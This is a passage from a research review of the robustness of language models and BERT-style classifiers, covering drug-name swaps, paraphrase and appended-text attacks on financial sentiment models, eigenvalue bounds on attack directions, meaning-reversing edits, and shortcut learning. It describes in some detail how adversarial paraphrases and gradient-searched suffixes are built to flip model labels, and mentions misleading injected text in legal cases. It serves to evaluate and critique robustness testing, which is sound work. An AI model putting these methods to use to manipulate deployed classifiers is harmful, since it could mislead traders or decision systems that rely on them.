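Drug names allow a cleaner test, because official catalogues record which names refer to the same substance. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) built the RABBITS dataset from two collections of multiple-choice medical questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. They took the names of 2,271 generic drugs and 6,961 brands from RxNorm, the US National Library of Medicine's drug catalogue. Because a generic drug often has several brands, experts reviewed the list until each generic name was matched to one brand.

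A program then swapped the names in the questions and answers, and two physicians removed items in which the swap caused an error, an ambiguity or a contradiction. This left 378 MedQA questions with 816 swaps from generic to brand, and 348 MedMCQA questions with 626. The 29 swaps from brand to generic were too few to analyse.

Switching to brand names lowered accuracy by 4% on average, and by 1% to 10% depending on the model. Every open model with at least seven billion parameters did worse. Llama-3-70B, one of the more accurate models on the original questions, fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. Commercial models accessed online generally scored higher and lost less. These are net changes, so the share of answers that changed is probably larger. The study tested large language models answering questions without fine-tuning, and the effect on a BERT-style classifier could be larger or smaller.

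In a separate multiple-choice test, the larger models matched brand names to generic names with over 97% accuracy, so a failure to link the two names doesn't explain their drops. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the models had instead memorised exam questions from their pretraining text. They searched Dolma, an open collection of 3.1 trillion tokens, for eight-token sequences from each question and found overlaps for 99% of MedQA's test questions and 34% of MedMCQA's.

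This explanation doesn't fit the results well. If models depended on memorised wording, changing the names should lower accuracy more on MedQA, but it fell further on MedMCQA. Gallifant and colleagues think the overlap likely explains this difference. That could be true if a model still recognises a heavily memorised question after the swap, but memorisation would then protect accuracy on MedQA instead of making it fragile.

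They also tested OLMo-1.7-7B, which was trained only on Dolma. Its accuracy fell from 40.9% to 37.9% on MedMCQA, a drop of about ten questions, and did not fall on MedQA. But its MedQA accuracy was only 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had little room to fall. The rarity of brand names is another possible cause, since they are less common than generic names in the pretraining collections searched.

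Later work suggests the form of the name matters too. Many generic names have an ending that marks the drug's class, such as "-olol" for beta blockers. *What's in a Name?* (2026) added real endings to invented names, and language models tended to answer as if the drugs existed and belonged to the matching class. They did so less often for nonsense words without such endings. Some models treated "tablecillin" as a plausible drug. The effect also appeared in models tuned on medical text, and in the multiple-choice task it was stronger in larger models. Only a few endings had a consistent effect across models and tasks.

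*When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026), an article from the research institute Ai2, describes a related experiment by Kaijie Mo and collaborators on the Olmo 3 language model. They replaced the ending of a drug's name, the rest of the name, or both with meaningless strings. For 51% to 59% of the drugs, depending on the test format, the model's answers barely differed between the real name and a made-up one. For another 12% to 18%, the answers appeared to depend on the ending. The ending seemed to matter more for drugs that were rarer in the training text.

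Swapping "atenolol" for its brand name, "Tenormin", removes the ending "-olol", which marks the drug as a beta blocker. Losing this clue may account for part of the performance drop in RABBITS, and comparing drugs with and without informative endings would test this. Names can also mislead models. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) found that language models rely too heavily on names when they identify the ingredients of Chinese drugs.

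### Paraphrases of financial news

A paraphrase can change several words and their order at once. Some financial sentiment tools only count words from lists of positive and negative terms, so rewording easily misleads them. *Sentiment Spin* (2023) used the language model GPT-3 to attack such tools on negative sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, a set of about 5,000 news sentences labeled by financial experts. The attacks succeeded close to 99% of the time. A transformer should be harder to mislead because it takes each word's context into account.

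In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Can Turetken (2024) tested FinBERT and FinGPT, a language model adapted to several financial tasks. They used GPT-4o, a general language model, to write paraphrases and chose among them using a measure based on embedding similarity. Can Türetken's master's thesis, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization* (2024), described an earlier version of the method that needed no correct labels, so an attacker could use it on any headline.

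A review of the version published in 2026, by tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the procedure:

1. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts.
2. The method gives each paraphrase a score, which is its similarity to the original as measured with GPT-4o, divided by its similarity as measured with the classifier under attack.
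3. GPT-4o checks that the high-scoring paraphrases have the same sentiment as the original.
4. The classifier labels up to three of them.

With sim_G for the similarity measured with GPT-4o and sim_F for the similarity measured with FinBERT, the score for a paraphrase x′ of sentence x is

$$\text{score}(x')=\frac{\text{sim}_G(x,x')}{\text{sim}_F(x,x')}$$

For example, a paraphrase with a similarity to the original of 0.96 under GPT-4o and 0.60 under FinBERT scores 1.6, while one with similarities of 0.98 and 0.95 scores only 1.03. The method ranks the first higher because it is close to the original under GPT-4o but far from it under FinBERT.

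The review calls this a black-box attack, while Leippold and Can Turetken call it white-box. The attack needs no gradients, but computing the score requires the classifier's internal vectors, which someone who can only submit text would not have. This is a small obstacle to attacking FinBERT, because anyone can download the model.

The review gives these shares of sentences whose label changed:

| Dataset | FinBERT | FinGPT |
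|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Twitter Financial News Sentiment | 54% | low 40s |
| SEntFiN (financial news) | 50% | low 40s |

According to the review, FinBERT's accuracy on the Financial PhraseBank fell from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. These figures are consistent with the table. FinBERT lost 26.2 points while 30% of its labels changed, which leaves about four points for changes that did not turn a correct label into a wrong one. A second account, *tripping up sentiment indicators* by klementoninvesting, covers a 2025 version of the paper and reports that typically about 40% of labels changed and accuracy fell by 20%. This larger gap is plausible for datasets on which the classifiers initially made more mistakes, because some label changes would then correct a mistake.

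FinBERT was fine-tuned on sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, so the 97.2% figure probably overstates its accuracy on new sentences. This overlap may also explain why FinBERT was more stable on that dataset than on the other two. Fine-tuning moves training examples further from the decision boundary, so a paraphrase has to change the sentence's vector more to flip the label.

The review describes three recurring weaknesses. The classifiers depend on words such as "rose" and "up", and can miss a comparison between two figures when those words are absent. FinBERT also misreads good news about losses. Replacing "narrowed" with "fell" in a sentence about a company's net loss can change the label from positive to negative. The word "fall" can also cause a neutral forecast to be labelled negative when it only means that sales will be between two figures.

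However, these patterns don't explain the review's opening example. The original sentence reports that operating profit rose 10 percent, from 515 to 566 million euros, and the classifier labels it positive. The paraphrase leaves out the percentage, and the classifier labels it neutral. The paraphrase contains both "increased" and "up", so a lack of directional words can't be the cause.

The two models also fail in different ways. FinGPT changed 35% of its positive predictions to neutral on the Twitter dataset and 36% on SEntFiN. According to the review, direct changes from positive to negative were below 11% for FinGPT, but above 20% for FinBERT on the Financial PhraseBank. For a trader, a change to neutral removes a signal to buy, while a change to negative can turn it into a signal to sell.

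GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, helped to rank them and approved their sentiment, so it could have missed the same distinction at every step. The paraphrases were also chosen because FinBERT's vectors for them were unusually far from those of the originals, so the results don't show how often a journalist's ordinary rewording would change a label. The review nevertheless treats such failures as typical of these classifiers. Deliberate attacks also need access to the text. According to the second account, an outsider would have to break into a fund's news feed, but a company can choose the wording of its own announcements.

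### ChameleonAttack and its 93.4% success rate

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, report a much higher success rate, 93.4%, for their method, ChameleonAttack. The method adds text to the end of a sentence instead of rewording it. It first treats each added token as a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, so that it can search with gradients, then gradually pushes each mixture towards a single token. The resulting string is usually gibberish, so a second language model turns it into fluent text.

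The paper counts a success when the model's response is "a successful compromise", and divides the successes by all the items in the dataset. Unlike the usual attack success rate, this formula includes items the model had already misclassified, which could inflate the result. The 93.4% is the highest of eight results for FinBERT and comes from positive posts in the Twitter dataset. The others range from 91.3% to 93.3%.

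In another table, the paper also uses "success rate" for a drop in accuracy, measured in percentage points. The accuracy of one financial agent, a system that uses a language model to analyse stocks, fell from 89.4% to 36.2%, which the paper reports as a success rate of 53.2%. Dividing the drop by the original accuracy would give about 60%.

It is also unclear how often the added text leaves the correct label unchanged. On the Financial PhraseBank, the edited sentences had an average similarity of 0.85 to the originals, and a language model rated their naturalness at 4.5 out of 5. Neither score measures whether the sentiment stayed the same. A positive sentence with an added warning that profits will soon shrink could still read naturally and resemble the original, but a reader might reasonably no longer call it positive.

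The search for damaging text accounts for most of the effect. When Liu and colleagues started from random tokens and made them fluent in the same way, the success rate was 12.3%, compared with 92.5% for the full method. The comparison with earlier attacks is less informative. In Liu and colleagues' tests, TextFooler succeeded on only 9% to 12% of items against an ordinary BERT model, compared with about 87% on film reviews in its original tests. The tasks differ, but a gap this large suggests that the settings differ too.

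Errors in sentiment labels can also cost money. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026) found that manipulating stock news on a single day could reduce a simulated trading system's profits in a 14-month test.

### The direction that moves FinBERT most

The paraphrase attack on FinBERT looks for a sentence that FinBERT places far from the original, but that Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, places close to it in meaning. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) works out mathematically how much damage such a sentence can do.

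Real wording changes in jumps, but the theory treats small changes near a sentence as continuous and describes each one with a list of numbers, u. To a first approximation, the change moves FinBERT's vector by J_M u and Sentence-BERT's by J_P u, where J_M and J_P are matrices of derivatives. The squared distances are

$$\text{FinBERT: } u^{T}Au,\quad A=J_M^{T}J_M\qquad\qquad \text{Sentence-BERT: } u^{T}Bu,\quad B=J_P^{T}J_P$$

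Each of these is a quadratic form, which means a weighted sum of the squares and products of the numbers in u. The most effective direction for an attacker is the one that maximises their ratio:

$$\lambda^{*}=\max_{u\neq 0}\frac{u^{T}Au}{u^{T}Bu}$$

The maximum, λ*, is the top generalised eigenvalue, which is the largest λ for which Au = λBu has a non-zero solution u. That solution gives the direction. If an attacker may move Sentence-BERT's vector by at most η (the budget), FinBERT's vector can move by at most η√λ*.

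Suppose a sentence can change in two independent ways: its word order or its verbs. One unit of change in word order moves FinBERT's vector by 2 and Sentence-BERT's by 1, so the ratio of squared distances is 4. One unit of change in the verbs moves FinBERT's vector by 1 and Sentence-BERT's by 0.2, so the ratio is 25. Changing the verbs is more effective because the attacker can change them more before reaching the limit on how far Sentence-BERT's vector may move. With a limit of 0.2, new verbs can move FinBERT's vector by 0.2 × √25 = 1.0, and new word order can move it by 0.2 × √4 = 0.4.

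A large movement doesn't always flip the label, because the vector may move parallel to the boundary between two labels instead of towards it. Let w be the direction at right angles to the boundary, scaled to length one, and let γ be the distance from the sentence's vector to the boundary. In the notation of the second section, γ is the log ratio log(p_a/p_b) divided by the length of w_a − w_b. Under the linear approximation, an attacker can flip the label exactly when

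$$\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w}>\gamma,\qquad \Sigma_w=w^{T}J_M B^{-1}J_M^{T}w$$

Σ_w measures how far a change can move the vector towards the boundary for a given budget, and it can never exceed λ*. In the example, if only changes in word order move the vector towards the boundary, and the distance to the boundary, γ, is 0.5, then the largest useful movement is 0.4 and the label stays the same. New verbs could move the vector by 1.0, but in another direction. A sentence is more fragile when Z_w, the smallest budget that allows a flip, is lower. Here Z_w = γ/√Σ_w = 0.5/2 = 0.25.

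Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari drew 200 of the Financial PhraseBank sentences on which all annotators agreed, and kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly. They estimated the matrices in two ways. First, they replaced each token with a mixture of tokens and calculated the derivatives directly. Second, for 185 of the sentences, they used paraphrases from Leippold and Can Turetken's attack, with a median of 35 per sentence.

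Σ_w was below λ* for every sentence, as the algebra requires. The median ratio of λ* to Σ_w was about 110 with mixed tokens and 30 with paraphrases. The square roots of these ratios show that, with mixed tokens, FinBERT's vector could typically move 11 times as far in its most sensitive direction as towards the boundary, and 5 times as far with paraphrases. A guarantee based on λ* alone, which rules out a flip when η√λ* is at most γ, is therefore too cautious to be of much use for FinBERT.

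Z_w ranked sentences by fragility fairly well. It separated sentences whose label a paraphrase could flip within the median budget from the others with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91. Its rank correlation with the smallest change that flipped the label was 0.58. But the test was not independent, because the same paraphrases supplied both the matrices and the flips. The experiment also didn't compare Z_w with the margin γ alone, so it is unclear how much the extra geometry improves the ranking.

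Z_w was much less accurate at estimating how large a change is needed to flip a label. For every sentence, the smallest change that flipped the label was larger than Z_w predicted. At the largest budgets, the formula predicted that 97% of sentences could flip, but the paraphrases flipped only 39%. One reason is that the linear approximation was accurate only up to a budget of about 0.03 in the test with mixed tokens, while no real paraphrase was closer than about 0.25 to the original sentence. The other reason is that the paraphrases covered the dangerous direction poorly. The share of sentences that flipped rose from 11% with four paraphrases per sentence to 31% with 25, so a classifier that withstands a short list of paraphrases may still fail on a longer one.

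## Changes of meaning that the classifier misses

Paraphrase and synonym tests count the labels that flip when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. A classifier can do well on both by keeping the same label, even if it would miss a word that reverses the meaning.

### Why a stable classifier can ignore a decisive word

The Financial PhraseBank, which supplied FinBERT's labelled sentences, comes from Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013), in *Good Debt or Bad Debt*. Their word list contains 252 financial terms for which a rise is good news, such as operating earnings, and 95 for which it is bad news, such as "liability". Most of these terms are neutral on their own. "Profit was 10 million" is a neutral statement, and only a change in the profit makes it good or bad news. The correct label therefore depends on a combination of two words:

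| | rises | falls |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | positive | negative |
| Loss | negative | positive |

A method that adds up one score per word cannot reproduce this table. With s for a word's score and a total above zero meaning good news, it would need

$$s(\text{profit})+s(\text{rises})>0,\qquad s(\text{loss})+s(\text{falls})>0$$

$$s(\text{profit})+s(\text{falls})<0,\qquad s(\text{loss})+s(\text{rises})<0$$

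Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that the sum of all four scores is positive, but adding the two in the second line shows that the same sum is negative.

A transformer can learn the combination, because self-attention can merge "loss" and "falls" into one vector, but fine-tuning does little to teach this if few training sentences require it. Suppose 95 of every 100 training sentences about rises and falls concern profits or sales. A rule based only on the verb classifies those 95 correctly. Its prediction also stays the same under any paraphrase that keeps the direction of the verb, so it would appear robust in a paraphrase test. The verb resembles what Tramèr and colleagues call an overly robust feature, one that predicts the label in the dataset but stays the same under some edits that change the correct label. They show formally that such features lead to classifiers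 that are too stable.

Training for stability can make a classifier miss more changes of meaning. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT on random synonym swaps, antonym attacks succeeded more often, and the increase was larger for RoBERTa, from 56% to 67%. Part of the reason may be that the training took replacement words from the nearest neighbours in GloVe vectors, which can place opposites close together. Some examples may therefore have trained the models to treat a word and its opposite alike. Another form of adversarial training avoided this side effect. It cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 37% to 22% and left that of antonym attacks at about 57%. On a second task, spotting duplicate questions, it lowered both rates.

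### "Losses dropped" and "earnings dropped"

Cioboata and Bildea tested FinBERT by reversing financial terms in sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, SEntFiN and a collection of financial tweets. They used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to select 317 of 657 candidate sentences and swap terms from a fixed list, for example replacing "profit" with "loss" or "revenue" with "cost". They instructed it to leave names and numbers unchanged.

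FinBERT kept its label for 288 of the 317 sentences, an unchanged-label rate of 90.85% (the paper's "attack success rate"):

| FinBERT's original label | Sentences | Label unchanged | Unchanged-label rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 213 | 191 | 89.7% |
| Negative | 100 | 94 | 94.0% |
| Neutral | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |

Cioboata and Bildea write that the swaps worked best on positive sentences, but their own figures show a slightly higher rate for negative ones.

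One headline reported that the earnings of Österreichische Post, the Austrian postal company, had dropped by 16%, and FinBERT correctly labelled it negative. The altered headline reported that the company's losses had dropped by 16%, which should make the label positive, but FinBERT still labelled it negative. Another sentence reported that Neste Oil's operating profit rose from 112 to 145 million euros. FinBERT labelled it positive, and gave the same label when "operating cost" replaced "operating profit".

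FinBERT did change its label for a sentence about the textile company Marimekko, from positive when operating profit grew to negative when operating loss grew. Cioboata and Bildea credit the model with understanding this sentence, but a simple sum of word scores would give the same six labels. For example, "rose" and "grew" could score +1, "dropped" −1, "loss" −3, and "profit", "earnings" and "cost" 0. "Loss grew" then scores −2, which is correctly negative, while "losses dropped" scores −4 and "cost rose" scores +1, which are FinBERT's two mistakes. These scores can't be the full explanation, because with "loss" at −3, most sentences about rising profits would become negative when "loss" replaced "profit". FinBERT kept 191 of its 213 positive labels, so either "loss" has less influence than that or most of those sentences received other swaps, such as "cost" for "revenue".

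The same weakness appears in unedited sentences. In the paper that introduced FinBERT, Araci (2019) describes a report of a pre-tax loss of 0.3 million euros, compared with 2.2 million in an earlier quarter. The annotators labelled it positive because the loss had shrunk, but FinBERT labelled it negative. Araci calls this the most common type of failure and attributes it to the model's inability to tell which figure is higher.

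Tokenisation is an unlikely cause. Common terms such as "profit" and "losses" are single tokens in FinBERT's vocabulary, so a swap usually replaces one token with another. Cioboata and Bildea found that 96.21% of the altered sentences had as many tokens as the originals. The label stayed the same for 90.82% of these sentences and 91.67% of the rest. These percentages work out to 277 of 305 sentences and 11 of 12, so the second group is too small for its rate to mean much by itself. But in 277 of the 288 sentences with unchanged labels, no later word had moved to a new position, so shifts in position can't explain those 277 results.

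Cioboata and Bildea propose instead that FinBERT's attention weights are higher for verbs and numbers than for the financial term. This explanation fits the examples, but they leave measuring attention to the swapped terms to future work.

### Whether the swaps really reversed the sentiment

The study reports no human labels for the altered sentences, which Gemini both chose and rewrote, so the swaps themselves need checking.

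Replacing "profit" with "loss" reverses the news if the sentence reports a rise or a fall. The effect of replacing "revenue" with "cost" is less clear. Malo and colleagues' annotators judged how a sentence might affect the share price. Rising costs are usually bad news, but they can also accompany growth, so some annotators might choose "neutral". In the PhraseBank, pairs of annotators agreed 98.7% of the time when separating positive from negative sentences, but only 75.2% when separating positive from neutral ones. Other swaps could produce sentences with no clear sentiment. If "earnings beat expectations" became "losses beat expectations", a reader could not tell whether the losses were larger or smaller than expected.

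An unchanged label can be correct if the original label was wrong. Suppose FinBERT mistakenly labels as "positive" a sentence reporting a profit of 0.3 million euros, down from 2.2 million a year earlier. After "profit" is replaced with "loss", the sentence reports a loss that shrank from 2.2 to 0.3 million, so "positive" is correct. The study would still count the unchanged label as a failure.

These problems make the exact figure unreliable but are unlikely to overturn the main finding. FinBERT changed only 29 labels. Even if only half of the swaps had reversed the correct label, FinBERT would have missed at least 82% of the reversals (1 − 29/158), assuming its original labels were right.

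The study can't show that financial pretraining caused the problem, because it didn't test a general model. Araci's results give some reason to doubt that pretraining was the cause. Ordinary BERT, fine-tuned on the same PhraseBank sentences, reached 85% accuracy, compared with 86% for FinBERT. Both models learned sentiment from the same labels, so both could have learned to rely on the verb.

A comparison with a general model exists for unedited news. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) sorts 1,200 test articles by the kind of language that determines their sentiment:

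| Type of text | LLaMA-3 | FinBERT | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple positive or negative wording | 81.2% | 75.6% | 64.1% |
| Negation | 78.1% | 68.1% | 46.2% |
| Contrast between clauses | 80.3% | 69.4% | 43.8% |
| Numbers | 77.4% | 70.1% | 51.9% |

Accuracy is lower on negation than on simple wording, by 3.1 points for LLaMA-3, 7.5 for FinBERT and 17.9 for the word list. FinBERT therefore interprets combinations of words better than the word list, but not as well as LLaMA-3. LLaMA-3 is also a much larger model of a newer design, so its lead is weak evidence about the effect of domain pretraining. The sample was chosen to balance articles on which the models agreed and disagreed, so the accuracies don't represent performance on ordinary news.

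### Deleting clinical evidence from speech transcripts

Another way to test for undersensitivity is to delete the evidence a decision should rest on. Novikova (2021), in *Robustness and Sensitivity of BERT Models Predicting Alzheimer’s Disease from Text*, fine-tuned a general BERT model, with no clinical pretraining, to recognise Alzheimer's disease in transcripts of people describing a picture. The test set had 48 transcripts, half from people with the disease.

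Novikova deleted filled pauses ("um" and "uh"), which can be a sign of impairment, and every performance score stayed the same. Deleting all information units, which are the people, places, objects and actions that a speaker mentions when describing the picture, lowered accuracy only from 83% to 81%. Novikova concludes that BERT is not sensitive enough to clinically important information.

BERT's predictions shifted considerably towards Alzheimer's, however. It labelled 31 transcripts as Alzheimer's, up from 22. It correctly identified 23 of the 24 people with Alzheimer's, up from 19, but the number of healthy people it labelled correctly fell from 21 to 16. Accuracy barely changed because the four extra correct answers nearly offset the five extra mistakes.

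A clinician might expect a shift in that direction, since a description that mentions hardly anything in the picture sounds more impaired. The unchanged labels are also hard to call errors, because deleting words from a transcript doesn't change whether the speaker has the disease. The stronger evidence against BERT is that a harmless edit, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms, raised the number of Alzheimer's labels from 22 to 29, almost as much as deleting all the information units did. With so few transcripts, neither change in accuracy was statistically significant.

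### Separate scores for the two failures

A test can show whether a model reacts to the right changes only if it includes both edits that change the meaning of a text and edits that preserve it. *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes a competition built on this idea. Its dataset, NLI4CT, pairs reports of breast cancer trials with short statements, and a system must decide whether the report supports the statement (entailment) or contradicts it.

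The organisers made 5,000 altered versions of 500 test statements. They used language models for the rewording and had people correct the results, a check that the FinBERT study lacked. One statement gives the length of a treatment as 14 days. Changing this to "2 weeks" preserves the label, while "3 hours" reverses it. The organisers also paraphrased statements, rewrote them to contradict the report, or added medical definitions irrelevant to the answer.

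With f equal to 1 for entailment and 0 for contradiction, x for the original statement and x′ for the altered one, the two scores are

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{1}{N}\sum|f(x)-f(x')|\qquad\qquad \text{consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum\big(1-|f(x)-f(x')|\big)$$

Faithfulness is the share of label-changing edits that change the system's prediction, counting only statements it originally got right, so it equals one minus the rate of undersensitivity. Consistency is the share of label-preserving edits that leave the prediction unchanged, whether or not it is correct. A system that always answers "entailment" has a consistency of 1 and a faithfulness of 0, while one that guesses at random scores about 0.5 on both.

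The table shows a selection of the 25 systems. F1 refers to the unedited statements.

| Model | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (better of two systems) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| SOLAR 10.7B (better of two systems) | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| DeBERTa (average of five systems) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| BioLinkBERT | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| SciFive | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| BART | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
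| BERT | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

GPT-4 and DeBERTa scored almost the same on unedited statements but very differently on faithfulness. BioLinkBERT, a biomedical model, kept its old answer for 41% of the reversed statements, and SciFive, a biomedical version of the language model T5, did so for 72%. The teams' training methods and model sizes varied too much for these scores to isolate the effect of domain pretraining.

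The system based on BART, a general model, changed its answer for 61% of the label-preserving edits but only 3% of the label-changing ones. A system that answered "entailment" to nearly every altered statement would produce this pattern.

High faithfulness may partly reflect how the systems were trained, because several teams used edits they had generated themselves. Jullien and colleagues caution that these systems may handle unfamiliar edits less well. Statements rewritten as contradictions always have the label "contradiction", so they count towards faithfulness only if the original label was "entailment". A system that tends to reject unfamiliar wording would therefore score higher on these statements, but it would be less consistent on paraphrases of true statements.

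Systems with higher faithfulness also tended to have higher consistency, with a rank correlation of 0.71 overall and 0.39 among the ten systems with the highest F1. Jullien and colleagues take this as evidence against a strict trade-off between the two. Their finding is compatible with the results of Chen and colleagues, because a more capable system can beat a weaker one on both scores even if training a single model to ignore synonyms can make it miss more antonyms.

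### Legally decisive and irrelevant edits

In law, the distinction between the two kinds of edit is explicit because statutes specify which facts matter. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether language models pick the right articles of Chinese criminal law. The test used 8,000 pairs of short cases, each with an original and an edited version. An edit to one bribery case adds a voluntary surrender, which makes Article 67 apply. Other edits change a defendant's intent, the amount of money or the severity of the harm.

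Their framework also lists changes that should make no difference, such as the defendant's gender or the writing style. However, the main test of irrelevant edits was harsher, using court cases that ended with misleading text, such as an invented legal authority or an order to reach a particular verdict. This measures resistance to manipulation more than stability under ordinary rewording.

All the systems in these tests used GPT-5.2, a general model. Chen, Cai and colleagues also built LexGuard around it. One copy of the model extracts facts and possible charges as a prosecutor would, and another does so for the defence. A logic program then checks whether the facts meet the conditions of each legal article. The formal rules contain no variable for gender or wealth, so these can affect the result only through the earlier steps.

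| Result | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with worked examples | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right articles after a decisive edit | 69.1% | 73.6% | 77.0% |
| Same answer after misleading text | 5.7% | 7.4% | 26.0% |
| Correct answers that misleading text made wrong | 56.3% | 53.6% | 49.9% |

After a decisive edit, GPT-5.2 failed to give exactly the right articles in about 31% of cases. These failures may not all be undersensitivity, because the model may have changed its answer to the wrong articles. LexGuard does better on a separate "change alignment" score, 0.84 to 0.74, but the paper defines this score in two ways, once as the share of answers that change and once as an average accuracy score.

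The results for misleading text are much weaker evidence. An answer counts as correct only if it lists every applicable article and no others, and real cases often involve four or five articles. GPT-5.2 was right both before and after the attack in only 0.8% of cases, which implies that it was right beforehand in about 2%. In a breakdown of LexGuard's results, one attack's 100% success rate is based on only three initially correct cases. The breakdown also conflicts with the overall results, which report that LexGuard was right both before and after the attack in 15.7% of cases. In every group of the breakdown, it was right after the attack in at most 6% of cases.

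Chen, Cai and colleagues measured the accuracy of two Chinese legal models, LexiLaw and DISC-LawLLM, only on unedited cases, so their study doesn't show how legal pretraining affects either failure.

LexGuard itself scored lowest on edits to a defendant's mental state or role in the crime. It scored 51% for choosing the specific offence on 24 such cases, compared with 81% on 98 cases with edits to the defendant's conduct. Changing a single word, such as "knowingly" to "unknowingly", can determine which offence applies.

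## Shortcuts learned from labelled specialised text

A classifier that ignores a decisive word such as "knowingly" must base its label on something else in the text, such as a topic, layout or stock phrase that tends to appear with that label in the training examples.

### How a shortcut lowers the training loss

Take an invented training set of 1,000 abstracts, half of them randomized trials and half case reports. Most of the trials are about heart disease, and most of the case reports are about rare tumours:

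| | Heart disease | Rare tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | 450 | 50 |
| Case report | 50 | 450 |

A rule based only on the disease gives the correct label for 900 of the 1,000 abstracts. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label that the disease suggests, its average loss is 0.9 × log(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log(1/0.1), or about 0.33. A classifier that assigns 0.5 to both labels has a loss of 0.69, so training favours the rule. But in the 100 abstracts where the disease suggests the wrong label, the rule's loss is 2.30 per abstract.

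Worst-group accuracy exposes this kind of failure. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) defines a group as a combination of a label and a value of the spurious feature, such as waterbirds photographed in front of land. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group has the lowest:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\;\Pr\big[f(x)=O(x)\,\big|\,x\text{ is in group }g\big]$$

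For the disease rule it is 0%, while the average accuracy is 90%.

A classifier can follow a shortcut even if it also recognises real evidence. Suppose the wording about methods points to the right label in 80% of the abstracts in every group. The best way to combine the two clues is to add their log odds, which are log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 for the disease and log(0.8/0.2) = 1.4 for the methods. The disease determines the label whenever the two conflict, so worst-group accuracy is still 0%. If the classifier could read the methods well enough to be right 95% of the time, their log odds would be 2.9, so the methods would determine the label instead and worst-group accuracy would rise to 95%. A classifier is therefore most likely to rely on a shortcut when the real evidence is hard to interpret, which is common in specialised text.

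One remedy is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports that it raises worst-group accuracy considerably and only slightly lowers average accuracy, provided that strong regularisation stops the model from fitting the training data too closely. However, it needs a group label for every training and validation example, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, so the developer must already know what the shortcut is. A low loss on a small training group also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on new examples from that group.

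### Pretrained models depend on a few counterexamples

Pretraining makes a classifier less dependent on shortcuts, but only if the training data contains examples that contradict them. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues studied this in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), using MultiNLI, a general dataset of 393,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. It usually does when the two share most of their words, so a classifier can learn to use word overlap as a shortcut. A separate test, HANS, contains pairs that break this pattern. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists".

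| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| RoBERTa (larger version) | 89.1% | 77.1% |

The pretrained models' advantage on HANS seems to come from a tiny part of the training data. MultiNLI has only 727 pairs in which the second sentence uses no new words but does not follow from the first. Tu and colleagues removed pairs of this kind, starting with those with the most word overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, the score expected from guessing. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop.

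The models also take longer to learn from counterexamples than from typical examples. BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS rose until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when accuracy on ordinary pairs levels off will therefore miss the later improvement on HANS.

Some shortcuts take more counterexamples to unlearn than others. In a second task, the models identified duplicate questions, and the training data had 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings. In a separate test, pretrained BERT got only 36.1% of such pairs right, while BERT without pretraining got 40.6%. These questions were longer and more complex than the HANS sentences. When the researchers trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of either kind, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but only about 90% on the questions.

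These datasets all contain general text, and specialised datasets are much smaller. MedNLI, the set of clinical sentence pairs used in the misspelling tests, has 11,232 training pairs. If counterexamples were as rare in MedNLI as in MultiNLI, it would contain about 21.

### What MedNLI's statements give away

MedNLI has shortcuts of its own, which come from how doctors wrote it. They read a line from a patient's medical history (the premise) and wrote three statements about the patient (the hypotheses): one definitely true, labelled "entailment", one that might be true, labelled "neutral", and one definitely false, labelled "contradiction". The label should depend on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than the 33.3% accuracy of guessing.

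Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, gave fastText, a simple non-transformer classifier, the hypotheses without the premises, and it scored an F1 of 62.6, far better than chance. The paper that introduced the dataset, *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), had already reported 61.9 for a similar test, compared with 67.0 on SNLI and 53.9 on MultiNLI, two general-domain datasets. Having doctors write the hypotheses instead of crowdworkers did not keep clues to the label out of them.

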